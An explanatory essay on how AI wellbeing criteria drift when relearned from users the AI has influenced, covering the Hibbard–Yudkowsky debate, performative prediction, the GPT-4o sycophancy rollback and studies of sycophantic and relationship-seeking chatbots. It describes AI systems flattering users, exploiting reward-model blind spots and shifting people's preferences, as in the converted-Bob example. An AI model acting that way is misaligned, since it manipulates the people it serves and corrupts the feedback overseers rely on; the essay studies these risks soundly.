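# Relearning wellbeing criteria from people whom AI has already influenced

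## Why wellbeing criteria would be relearned from people

Developers build some AI systems to improve people's lives, and these systems need a way to tell whether a person is doing well. A system might count smiles, read the tone of messages or ask for a score out of ten. The rule or learned model that turns this evidence into a verdict is the system's *recognition criterion*. Nobody can write down a good criterion in full, because people disagree about what a good life contains and cannot list everything they care about. The natural approach is to fit the criterion to human judgements by collecting many cases, asking people to rate them, and training a model to reproduce the ratings.

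A wellbeing criterion that developers fit only once becomes outdated, because people's circumstances and their opinions about how to live change. *Relearning* means refitting the criterion at intervals to fresh human judgements. By the second or third refit, many of the people giving judgements will have spent months or years talking to AI systems, perhaps including the one whose criterion is being refitted. *Exposure* is the kind, amount and duration of that contact. If exposure has changed how people judge a life, the refitted criterion will include that change, and the system will then pursue a target that its own past behaviour helped to set.

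A person's *standard* is what they count as a good or bad condition when judging a life. Someone may score their life higher because their condition has changed, for example because they have made friends, or because their standard has changed and friends matter less to them. A *reference point* is a source of judgement or measurement that should be less open to the AI's influence, so an operator can check the relearned criterion against it. One candidate is the ratings people gave before they first used an AI system.

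### A support chatbot with one adjustable weight

Suppose a company runs a support chatbot for people who are going through a bad time. Its recognition criterion has two ingredients, each on a scale from 0 to 10. *V* is how validated the user feels, that is, how far they feel that someone has heard them and taken their side. *G* is how the user is doing on other goods, close friendships above all. The criterion combines them with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

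score = *w* × *V* + (1 − *w*) × *G*

Every few months the company relearns *w*. It shows users descriptions of lives with known values of *V* and *G*, asks how well each life is going overall, and picks the *w* that reproduces their answers with the least error. For example, someone who feels well heard but rarely sees a friend might have *V* = 8 and *G* = 3 (all the numbers here are invented). Users who rate this life a 4 are in effect using a weight of 0.2, since 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. If users rate the same life a 6 a year later, the company learns a weight of 0.6. The users' standard must have changed, because the life they are rating is the same.

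It is harder to tell from people's ratings of their own lives whether they have adopted the new weight. A user whose score rises from 4 to 6 may have adopted it, or may have kept the old weight and made some friends. With *w* still at 0.2, a rise in *G* from 3 to 5.5 also produces a 6. A company that sees only the two scores cannot know which happened.

The difference matters because the weight affects what the chatbot does. One more point of validation adds *w* to the score, and one more point of everything else adds 1 − *w*. Once *w* passes 0.5, a point of validation adds more, and a chatbot can supply validation easily and immediately. The ranking of users also reverses at 0.5. Someone with *V* = 4 and *G* = 7 scores well above the isolated user at a weight of 0.2 (6.4 against 4) but below them at 0.6 (5.2 against 6).

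### From hard-wired happiness to relearned happiness

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison came up with the idea of having machines learn what happiness looks like, and later of having them keep relearning it. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) sought an alternative to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought laws were inevitably ambiguous and feared that a machine would search for loopholes in them. He proposed shaping the machine's motives instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced the behaviour that led to it and unhappiness discouraged it.

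By May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had objected that a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy a value of this sort equally well. He argued that such a value would seem to work until the machine had the power to produce such things. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that any intelligent mind would build a model of the world that connects happiness with family life, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and drug addiction with unhappiness.

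The objection became better known in a second form, from a 2006 draft book chapter in which Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's hard-wired values would tile the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory because the machine would be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, conceded that a machine could easily tell the two apart, but said this does not settle whether it would sort them into good and bad examples as people would. That sorting depends on what people want, which a set of training examples conveys only in part. His essay *Magical Categories*, on the site Read the Sequences, illustrates the point with a story he could never trace to a source. Army researchers train a network to spot camouflaged tanks, but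 it learns to spot cloudy days because all the tank photographs were taken under cloud.

By then Hibbard had changed his design. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he described two sets of learning processes. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the humans it currently recognises. The other learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as the first set defines it. He preferred this to a fixed recogniser because the world keeps changing, "especially under the influence of machine intelligence". In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he also argued for consulting people on the grounds that letting each person express their own wellbeing does more for human freedom than devising a complicated formula for it. On 7 June 2006, in the email thread about the draft chapter (*Re: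 Two draft papers*), he formally repudiated hard-wiring and challenged Yudkowsky to attack a stronger scenario. Its first condition was a machine that recognises human emotions as accurately as any human and "continually relearns that recognition as humans evolve".

Yudkowsky had already written that he saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He argued that fake agreement could satisfy the new one just as fake smiles could satisfy the old one, and gave the example of molecular loudspeakers that play sounds of approval. On 15 June Hibbard replied that humans broadly agree on how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with humans will learn to classify as they do.

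Yudkowsky worried that a reward for agreement may not produce the kind of agreement its designers intended, and that worry persists. But even if Hibbard is right, and the machine distinguishes real people from loudspeakers and matches their opinions faithfully, it can still go wrong, because it may have partly shaped those opinions. Hibbard gave the influence of machine intelligence as a reason to keep relearning, but did not ask what happens when that influence reaches the people the machine learns from.

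### Pleasure centres left permanently on

A shorter exchange in the same thread makes the gap explicit. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, thought Hibbard's stronger scenario failed immediately because a machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard pointed to his 2005 paper, where the goal is long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. Powell replied that a pleasure centre stuck in the "on" position *is* long-term satisfaction, and that if it is not, the machine can find the satisfaction centre and jam that.

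On 8 June Hibbard answered that people in this state would not meet most people's idea of long-term life satisfaction. He said that we recognise such satisfaction in people who are physically and socially active and who have love, meaningful work and curious conversation in their lives, and that the machine will recognise it as we do. He also said that these expressions of happiness may change as humans evolve, so the machine should keep relearning them.

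Learning wellbeing criteria from people works well if they are the people of 2006. They would say that something had gone badly wrong for a person whose brain was permanently stimulated, so a machine that had learned from them would leave the pleasure centres alone. Relearning the criteria at the next refit removes this protection, because by then the machine has been acting on people for some time. If some of them have had their pleasure centres switched on, the machine still classifies them as human and counts their agreement, and they will presumably report that life is wonderful. The criteria can also shift without surgery, if people who have lived with the machine come to think somewhat better of a life like the one it offers and the next criteria are learned from them.

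So Hibbard's answer holds only while the judges stay uninfluenced, or while enough of them do to outvote the rest. Nothing in the two-process design checks for that. A judgement that someone reached after years of reflection and a judgement that the machine induced last week arrive as the same kind of training data. (Hibbard came back to the question of whose judgements to use, and from when, in equations he published in 2014.)

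### What the judgement is a judgement of

Powell and Hibbard also disagreed about what wellbeing is. Philosophers use the word for what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Social scientists often use another notion, life satisfaction. These differences matter to an operator who relearns a criterion, because the same change in people's ratings can be mistaken under one account and correct under another.

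For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, and what a person says about their life is only evidence of that balance. Suppose the chatbot's users now rate the validated, friendless life at 6 where they used to rate it at 4. If that life feels no better than it did before, either the old ratings or the new ones are inaccurate, and the refit may well introduce an error. If users have come to enjoy validation more, they are better off and a higher score is correct. Hedonism does make Powell's scenario look like a success. The usual reply is Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an experience machine, which would give you the experiences you value most for the rest of your life. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. According to the encyclopedia, hedonism shouldn't be dismissed on the strength of that example alone.

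Life satisfaction is a person's own overall verdict on their life. Plant, in *Life Satisfaction and Its Discontents*, counts theories built on it among the few on which individuals decide what makes their lives go well. On these theories, there is no gap between a person's standard and her wellbeing. When the isolated user sincerely adopts the weight of 0.6, she is better off, and the refitted criterion is right about her. The only remaining objection is to how she came by her verdict. Plant (2026), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues that life satisfaction is not a plausible theory of wellbeing, but grants that life satisfaction surveys are useful. A company can therefore use survey scores as a measure without accepting that wellbeing consists in life satisfaction.

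On a desire theory, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, but influence can create those wants. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, which gives no pleasure, and you always have a dose to hand. If wellbeing is the sum of fulfilled desires, the injection has made your life better. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers to look at global desires, those about one's life as a whole. These settle the drug case because you did not want to become an addict and afterwards you wish you were not one. A chatbot that creates a craving for validation and then satisfies it is a harder case if the user ends up glad of it. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which he stays at home to read *King Lear* and never regrets it. He would not have regretted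 going to a party instead, so the absence of regret cannot show which evening was better. He proposes comparing how strong the preferences would have been in each alternative. Applying this to an AI system would require knowing what the same people would have wanted without it.

Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. If friendship is on the list, the isolated user is missing something however she rates her life, and a refit that raises the weight on validation is worse at detecting what she lacks. Parfit's examples of bad things include being deceived and being manipulated, so some kinds of AI influence would count as harms in themselves, whatever ratings resulted. But according to the encyclopedia, we have only reflective judgement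 to decide what belongs on the list, just as we have only reflective judgement to assess rival theories, and people whom AI has influenced reflect using the standards they hold after that influence.

### The order of the work

The company with the chatbot first has to find the drift by working out how the chatbot's behaviour could affect the ratings and whether there is evidence that AI changes judgements of this kind. Then it has to measure the drift, which means distinguishing users who have changed their minds about friends from users who have found some. Once it knows the drift's size and direction, it can choose reference points. People have proposed judgements from before exposure, estimates of what users would think with fuller information and time to reflect, bodily signals, and panels of citizens chosen largely by lot. Finally, the company has to decide whether to put 0.6 into the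 chatbot, stay at 0.2, or choose a figure in between.

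## How relearning drifts when AI shapes the people it learns from

Relearning a wellbeing criterion creates a feedback loop. The criterion shapes the chatbot's behaviour, that behaviour changes what some users count as a good life, and the company fits the next criterion to the changed users' judgements. Even if every step works as intended, the criterion can drift far from the one the same users would have produced if they had never used the chatbot.

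### The weight on validation, round by round

Suppose the chatbot's users would put a weight of 0.30 on validation if no AI had influenced them (the numbers are again invented). After each round of use, their weight becomes a blend of that figure and what they pick up from the chatbot:

new weight = (1 − *s*) × 0.30 + *s* × (current criterion + *b*)

Here *s* is the users' susceptibility, the share of their standard that they take from the chatbot. The overshoot, *b*, is how much more weight the chatbot's behaviour puts on validation than its criterion does. Overshoot is probably positive, because a chatbot can validate someone in every message but cannot provide a friendship, so users see a lot of validation however much weight the criterion gives friendship.

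Relearning then sets the criterion to the users' new weight, and the next round begins. With *s* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, the first round gives a criterion of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.38. The second gives 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.444.

| Refit | Criterion if *s* = 0.5 | Criterion if *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.495 |
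| 4 | 0.394 | 0.536 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.657 |
| Settles at | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The criterion stops moving when the users' new weight equals the criterion they have just lived with. Calling that value *c* gives *c* = (1 − *s*) × 0.30 + *s* × (*c* + *b*), which rearranges to

*c* = 0.30 + *s* × *b* / (1 − *s*)

The drift grows much faster than susceptibility does. Raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples the drift, from 0.10 to 0.40. Above *s* = 0.875 the formula gives a weight greater than 1, so in practice the criterion would end up measuring only validation. If *b* is zero, the criterion stays at 0.30 for any *s* below 1. Users can be very impressionable without causing any lasting drift, provided the chatbot doesn't keep pushing them in one direction.

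Suppose the company compares the criterion with current users' judgements at every refit. The two will agree exactly whether the weight is 0.30 or 0.70, because relearning has just made them agree. The company can see that the weight has risen since the last refit, but relearning is meant to pick up changes in opinion. The rises also get smaller (0.08, then 0.064, then 0.051), as they would if the criterion were converging on the right answer. To notice the drift, the company would need to know the original weight of 0.30, which no user holds after the first round.

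The formula optimistically assumes that people's original standard will always pull them back. If each round instead starts from the users' latest weight, as it might for people who grew up with the chatbot, every refit adds *s* × *b*, and the criterion rises until it reaches the maximum. Even at *s* = 0.5, it climbs by 0.05 a round and reaches 1 after fourteen refits.

### When retraining settles, and on what

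The general theory of such loops comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. A bank that rates an applicant as likely to default will charge her a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. When developers notice that their data have shifted, they usually retrain. Perdomo and colleagues describe this as choosing, at each step, the model that best fits the data produced under the previous model:

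θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the expected loss on data drawn from *D*(θₜ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, the loss measures its errors, and *D*(θ) is the distribution of data that appears while that model is in use. For the chatbot, θ is the weight it puts on validation, and *D*(θ) is the distribution of weights that users put on validation after using it for a while.

Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε is how far the data move when the model moves by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges on a single point, and each refit multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. With squared error on users' weights, γ and β are equal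 and ε is *s*, so the condition becomes *s* < 1 and each refit leaves a fraction *s* of the distance, as in the table.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction switches between 1 and 0, forever. A population that reacted against whatever its AI systems recommended could behave like this.

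Perdomo and colleagues call the model that retraining settles on *performatively stable*, meaning that it fits the data it produces better than any other model would. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each candidate is tested on the data that it would itself produce. Their example is a biased coin. Without any influence, the right parameter for predicting it is μ, but the prediction also tilts the coin, with strength ε. The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The optimal predictor exaggerates because exaggeration makes the coin's outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict.

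Neither point shows what the coin would have done if left alone. For the chatbot, a weight of 0.70 is stable, and it is also optimal because it has zero error on the users the chatbot has shaped. A company could satisfy both of the theory's conditions and still have no reason to think that 0.70 is a good weight. This matters to anyone who wants to use convergence as evidence that relearning is working, though it isn't a flaw in the theory, which is about predicting outcomes.

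Much of the later research concerns how to reach a stable point. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, lists methods that slow retraining or combine the results of several earlier training steps. Slower retraining would only delay the chatbot's drift. If the company moved the criterion only halfway towards users' current weight at each refit, it would still end up at 0.70.

Even the technical guarantees have limits. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal points lie close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model and the loss function is sharply curved. But according to *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025), Kabra and Patel found simple, realistic cases where retraining settles far from the optimum or never settles. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the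 same data. This excludes users who never return to their original standard, the case with the most drift. Still, the theory applies well beyond bank loans, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) links the stability results to the retraining of language models.

### Why training favours moving people

So far the overshoot *b* has been an assumption. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why training might produce something like it. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects a reward after each action. Normally the reward function is fixed. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, and let those actions change that state. The same action can then earn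 a different reward depending on her state when she rates it.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob initially rates seeing the content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at +100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken from Bob as he is at that moment, which the paper calls the *real-time reward*. The total is −100 after the first showing, 0 after the second and 800 after the tenth. From the third showing on, it is higher than if the system had left Bob alone, so over any period longer than two steps, the best policy by this measure is to convert him.

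Training that searches for high total reward can exploit the way Bob's ratings respond, as it can any other fact about the environment, even if the system doesn't care about conspiracies. The support chatbot is in a similar position. The isolated user, with 8 for validation and 3 for everything else, scores 4.5 when validation has a weight of 0.30 and 6.5 when it has a weight of 0.70. A chatbot can shift her standard far more easily than it can find her friends, and the shift adds two points without any change in her life.

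Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with one irreversible change of standard. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a real-time objective will favour making the change, as long as the system plans far enough ahead. Making systems short-sighted isn't always safer, because some kinds of influence raise reward at once and do their damage later. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement today and erodes trust afterwards, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it.

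Asking people to judge afterwards doesn't help either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences, raters compare answers they have already read. Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring everything by the person's final state. Under that objective, the system scores higher by converting Bob, even if it acts only once.

We can't tell from the rewards alone that converting Bob is wrong, though most readers will feel that it is. The rewards could be exactly the same if the system were offering piano lessons that Bob dreads now and would come to love. No policy is best by both Bob's current standards and the ones he would come to hold, so someone has to decide which standards count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ones based on people's initial judgements, on how those judgements would have shifted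 without the AI, or on a privileged set of judgements. They find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. They use small, invented examples and assume that the system's designers know exactly how people's evaluations change. These examples show that the incentives can arise, but not how often they do in deployed systems.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets and instead govern how AI systems change them. They also cite evidence that asking people about their preferences helps form them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If Kanwal and Tran are right, the company's rating exercise helps shape the standards it measures, and the way the company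 describes the lives being rated could contribute to the drift.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user feedback helped make a deployed model noticeably more sycophantic. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

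The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought the effect was probably amplified by user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers.

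OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because users tend to like a model that has learned to please them. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later described this as the wrong call.

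The episode is good evidence that users' judgements shape the system's behaviour, but it provides little evidence for the other part of the loop, in which that behaviour changes users. The update was live for only a few days, and OpenAI does not report that anyone's standards changed. OpenAI was also diagnosing its own failure, and it published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

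In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would change how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret, but not with influence that they end up endorsing. A user whose standard has moved to 0.70 will be satisfied in the long term too, and Carroll and colleagues' result suggests that a longer horizon can make moving her standard more worthwhile.

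### Lock-in without any incentive

Hibbard hoped that continual relearning would keep a machine's model of happiness current as people change. But Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining may not get people out of a state the system has put them in. If the company asks Bob what he wants after its system has converted him, he may well ask for more conspiracy content. In this state, called *lock-in*, influenced people keep endorsing the criteria that keep them influenced.

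Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that something similar can happen even if no system has an incentive to influence anyone. They use "lock-in" more broadly, for ideas or beliefs that become dominant and then persist. In their model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person repeatedly takes private, noisy measurements and consults an AI system that pools everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, but it already includes their own earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then pools these overconfident beliefs and passes the inflated confidence back to them.

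Whether this matters depends on the number of agents *N* (one AI and *N* − 1 people), how far the AI trusts each person (λ₁), and how far each person trusts the AI (λ₂). If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, the probability of converging on the truth is zero, however many measurements people take. With 100 people and one AI, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. A trust level of 1 would mean treating the other's belief as equal to one's own. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a very large population would not automatically cross the threshold.

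Unlike the chatbot formula, this model doesn't need a steady push in one direction to produce drift. Chance errors in the early measurements are enough, because the loop amplifies them. But the model assumes there is a true value that people can get wrong. Whether validation has a true weight depends on one's theory of wellbeing, and for someone who equates wellbeing with life satisfaction, it may not have one. That person could still worry that unearned confidence grows and other views disappear.

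Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents, each played by a small language model (GPT-4.1-Nano), with opinions on a contested question from a Reddit debating forum. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. On each of four topics the group converged towards an extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic the average opinion moved from near 0.5 to near 0.9. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence during the simulation. Language models following such instructions may converge much more readily than people would.

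The team looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI models through a third-party site over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely the concepts were spread across the tree. Their main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

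Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, diversity also turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. This finding is more suggestive, because if newer versions have absorbed more recent human data, a loop running through training should change the trend at those dates. The team then followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who they were. All six versions of this analysis showed a negative effect on diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

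Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as early-stage and say they do not know why diversity drops when a new version arrives. Other things may have changed at the same time. The measure also tracks what people write to a chatbot, and people may write about fewer topics without changing their beliefs. The study gives a company that relearns wellbeing criteria a reason to watch for narrowing opinion among its users, but it doesn't show that those users' standards for a good life have converged.

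### What fixed reference data can do

In 2026 several groups studied loops in which each generation of a model learns from data that the previous generation produced or shaped. Some of their findings hold even if people's preferences never change. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how a chatbot can exploit blind spots in its reward model, the learned stand-in for human approval. Retraining the reward model on the resulting data then reinforces the errors. The paper proposes that the chatbot's training take account of its effect on later reward models. That makes sense if the reward model has a fixed truth to approach. But if the raters can also change, rewarding a system for steering future criteria is uncomfortably close to the problem with Bob.

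Human selection can backfire as well. Earlier research found that a single isolated model comes to match people's preferences when developers train it on the outputs people prefer. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two models that train on each other's outputs. In one experiment with simple mathematical models, more human selection for the first model raised both models' scores when the coupling between them was weak. When the coupling was strong, it still helped the first model but lowered the second model's score. Many people use more than one AI system, so a company could refit its own criterion carefully and still see its system's behaviour shift because of another company's system.

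The closest match to the chatbot's loop is the model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026). In each round, a generative model produces a set of candidates, and users tend to choose the ones that suit their current preferences. Developers retrain the generative model on those choices, and users' preferences then move a small step towards the new model's average output. Nothing pulls preferences back to an original standard, so this loop resembles the version of the chatbot formula that never settles short of the maximum.

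If developers train a model only on outputs that users chose, any one type of output can take over, depending on the starting point. Wei and colleagues tested this with simulated users and an image generator that produced ten classes of picture. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. The model moved towards cats when the users initially preferred cats. An observer who saw only round 20 would find the model and users in close agreement, but could not tell from this that a different start would have led to a different result.

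Mixing in fixed reference data changed the outcome. When 90 per cent of each training batch came from the original, evenly balanced photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal from either starting point. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough reference data guarantees a single end state, but their proof relies on extremely loose worst-case bounds. At the settings used in the image experiment, the formula guarantees stability only if the share of user-chosen data is below roughly one part in ten billion. The stability seen with 10 per cent user-chosen data is therefore an experimental result that the theorem would not have predicted.

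The choice of reference data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted four minority classes to each keep at least 8 per cent of the output. All four fell short when evenly balanced photographs made up half of every batch. They stayed above the threshold when the reference set was weighted towards the classes that needed protecting, even though it made up only a third of each batch.

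The same idea works in the chatbot formula. Suppose that half of each refit comes from a reliable record of the uninfluenced weight, 0.30, and half from current users, with *s* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1 as before. The criterion now settles at about 0.37 instead of 0.70, and the users settle at about 0.43, so the criterion no longer matches the users. To reduce drift, the company has to accept a worse fit to its current users, and it has to be right that the 0.30 should still count. If users had good reasons of their own for valuing validation more, the reference data would also keep the criterion from fully reflecting that change.

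Wei and colleagues simulated all of their users. In the main experiments, preferences moved 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round, and the researchers found that other rates mostly changed how fast preferences drifted. They chose these rates rather than estimating them from real people.

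## Evidence that AI changes the judgements behind wellbeing criteria

The chatbot formula treats users' susceptibility, *s*, as a known number, but in practice whether people adopt standards from AI systems, and how much, has to be measured. Several experiments since 2024 are relevant, though none measured how much people think validation or friendship should count in judging a life. They measured related things, so it matters what changed in the participants in each experiment.

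When the isolated user of the support chatbot rates her life higher than before, her condition or her standard may have changed, but so may her beliefs. If she has come to think of the chatbot as a close friend, she will report more friendship even though she values friendship the same as before. Her desires can change too, with or without a change in the rating. She may want to talk to the chatbot more often, and a company that treats return visits as a sign of wellbeing would count that as an improvement. Anyone who fits a criterion to people's reports about their own lives could mistake any of these changes for another.

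### Less satisfied with the same amount of company

People who confided in a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks ended up slightly less satisfied with the people in their lives. This result comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 people in the United States. The sycophantic chatbot was GPT-4o instructed to affirm the user's views. The neutral chatbot was the same model with a second step that removed validating language.

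The researchers first asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. People wanted understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. When another 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two systems, the sycophantic one gave them more understanding and validation than the other but was no better at giving information.

Another 592 people had one conversation and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic system expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. The differences were 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations respectively (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread).

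In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on average on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. At that difference, a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time. The two groups did not detectably differ in how much time they spent with others.

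The trial compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, so it isolates the effect of flattery. It can't show whether using a chatbot at all makes people less satisfied with their friends. The researchers also listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge everyone else, and they have some evidence for it. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction to this narrowing, but they did not randomise the gap itself, so something else could have caused both the narrowing and the fall.

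But people's condition may also have changed. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused and less prosocial advice than the other systems, and the researchers had chosen topics on which validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. People who followed the advice might have spent the same number of hours in conversation but had worse conversations. In a follow-up with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not increase how much participants blamed the other person in a conflict. That weakens one version of this explanation, though twelve conversations could still have such an effect. The trial is consistent with a shift in people's standards but does not establish one.

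By the end of the three weeks, people in the sycophantic group were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. This change in desire is the kind that feeds back into training. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other styles to say theirs gave the most useful advice. A company that refits its criterion to what users choose would therefore be pushed towards more validation, which is the positive overshoot *b* that the formula assumed.

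Excluding vulnerable users when relearning the criteria would probably not help much. In the three-week trial, the main effects were no stronger among people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice.

### Wanting more of what people like less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied desire more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To control how much the AI tried to befriend people, they used a steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to turn a behaviour up or down. At one end, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal.

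Kirk and colleagues randomised how relationship-seeking the model was, whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between a month of use and a single conversation are weaker evidence than comparisons within either study.

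The table shows the average difference between people who had relationship-seeking models for the month and people who had relationship-avoiding ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Difference | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 | Liking |
| How likeable the AI is | +5.4 | Liking |
| How helpful the AI is | +0.2 (not significant) | Judged usefulness |
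| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Desire |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Desire |
| AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Belief |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 | Belief |
| AI assistants really are conscious | +4.9 | Belief |

Over time, people liked the relationship-seeking models less but wanted them more, which these averages don't show. In the first session, people found these models 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the warm models had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Yet each week people were sadder that their conversations were over, and this sadness grew faster with the warm models.

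Most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and some of it may be ordinary reluctance to see something end. The growth was also far from universal. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 45 per cent came to like the AI more and want it more, while 23 per cent came to want it more but like it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person comes to want the AI more but like it less. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the estimate was one in every 11.

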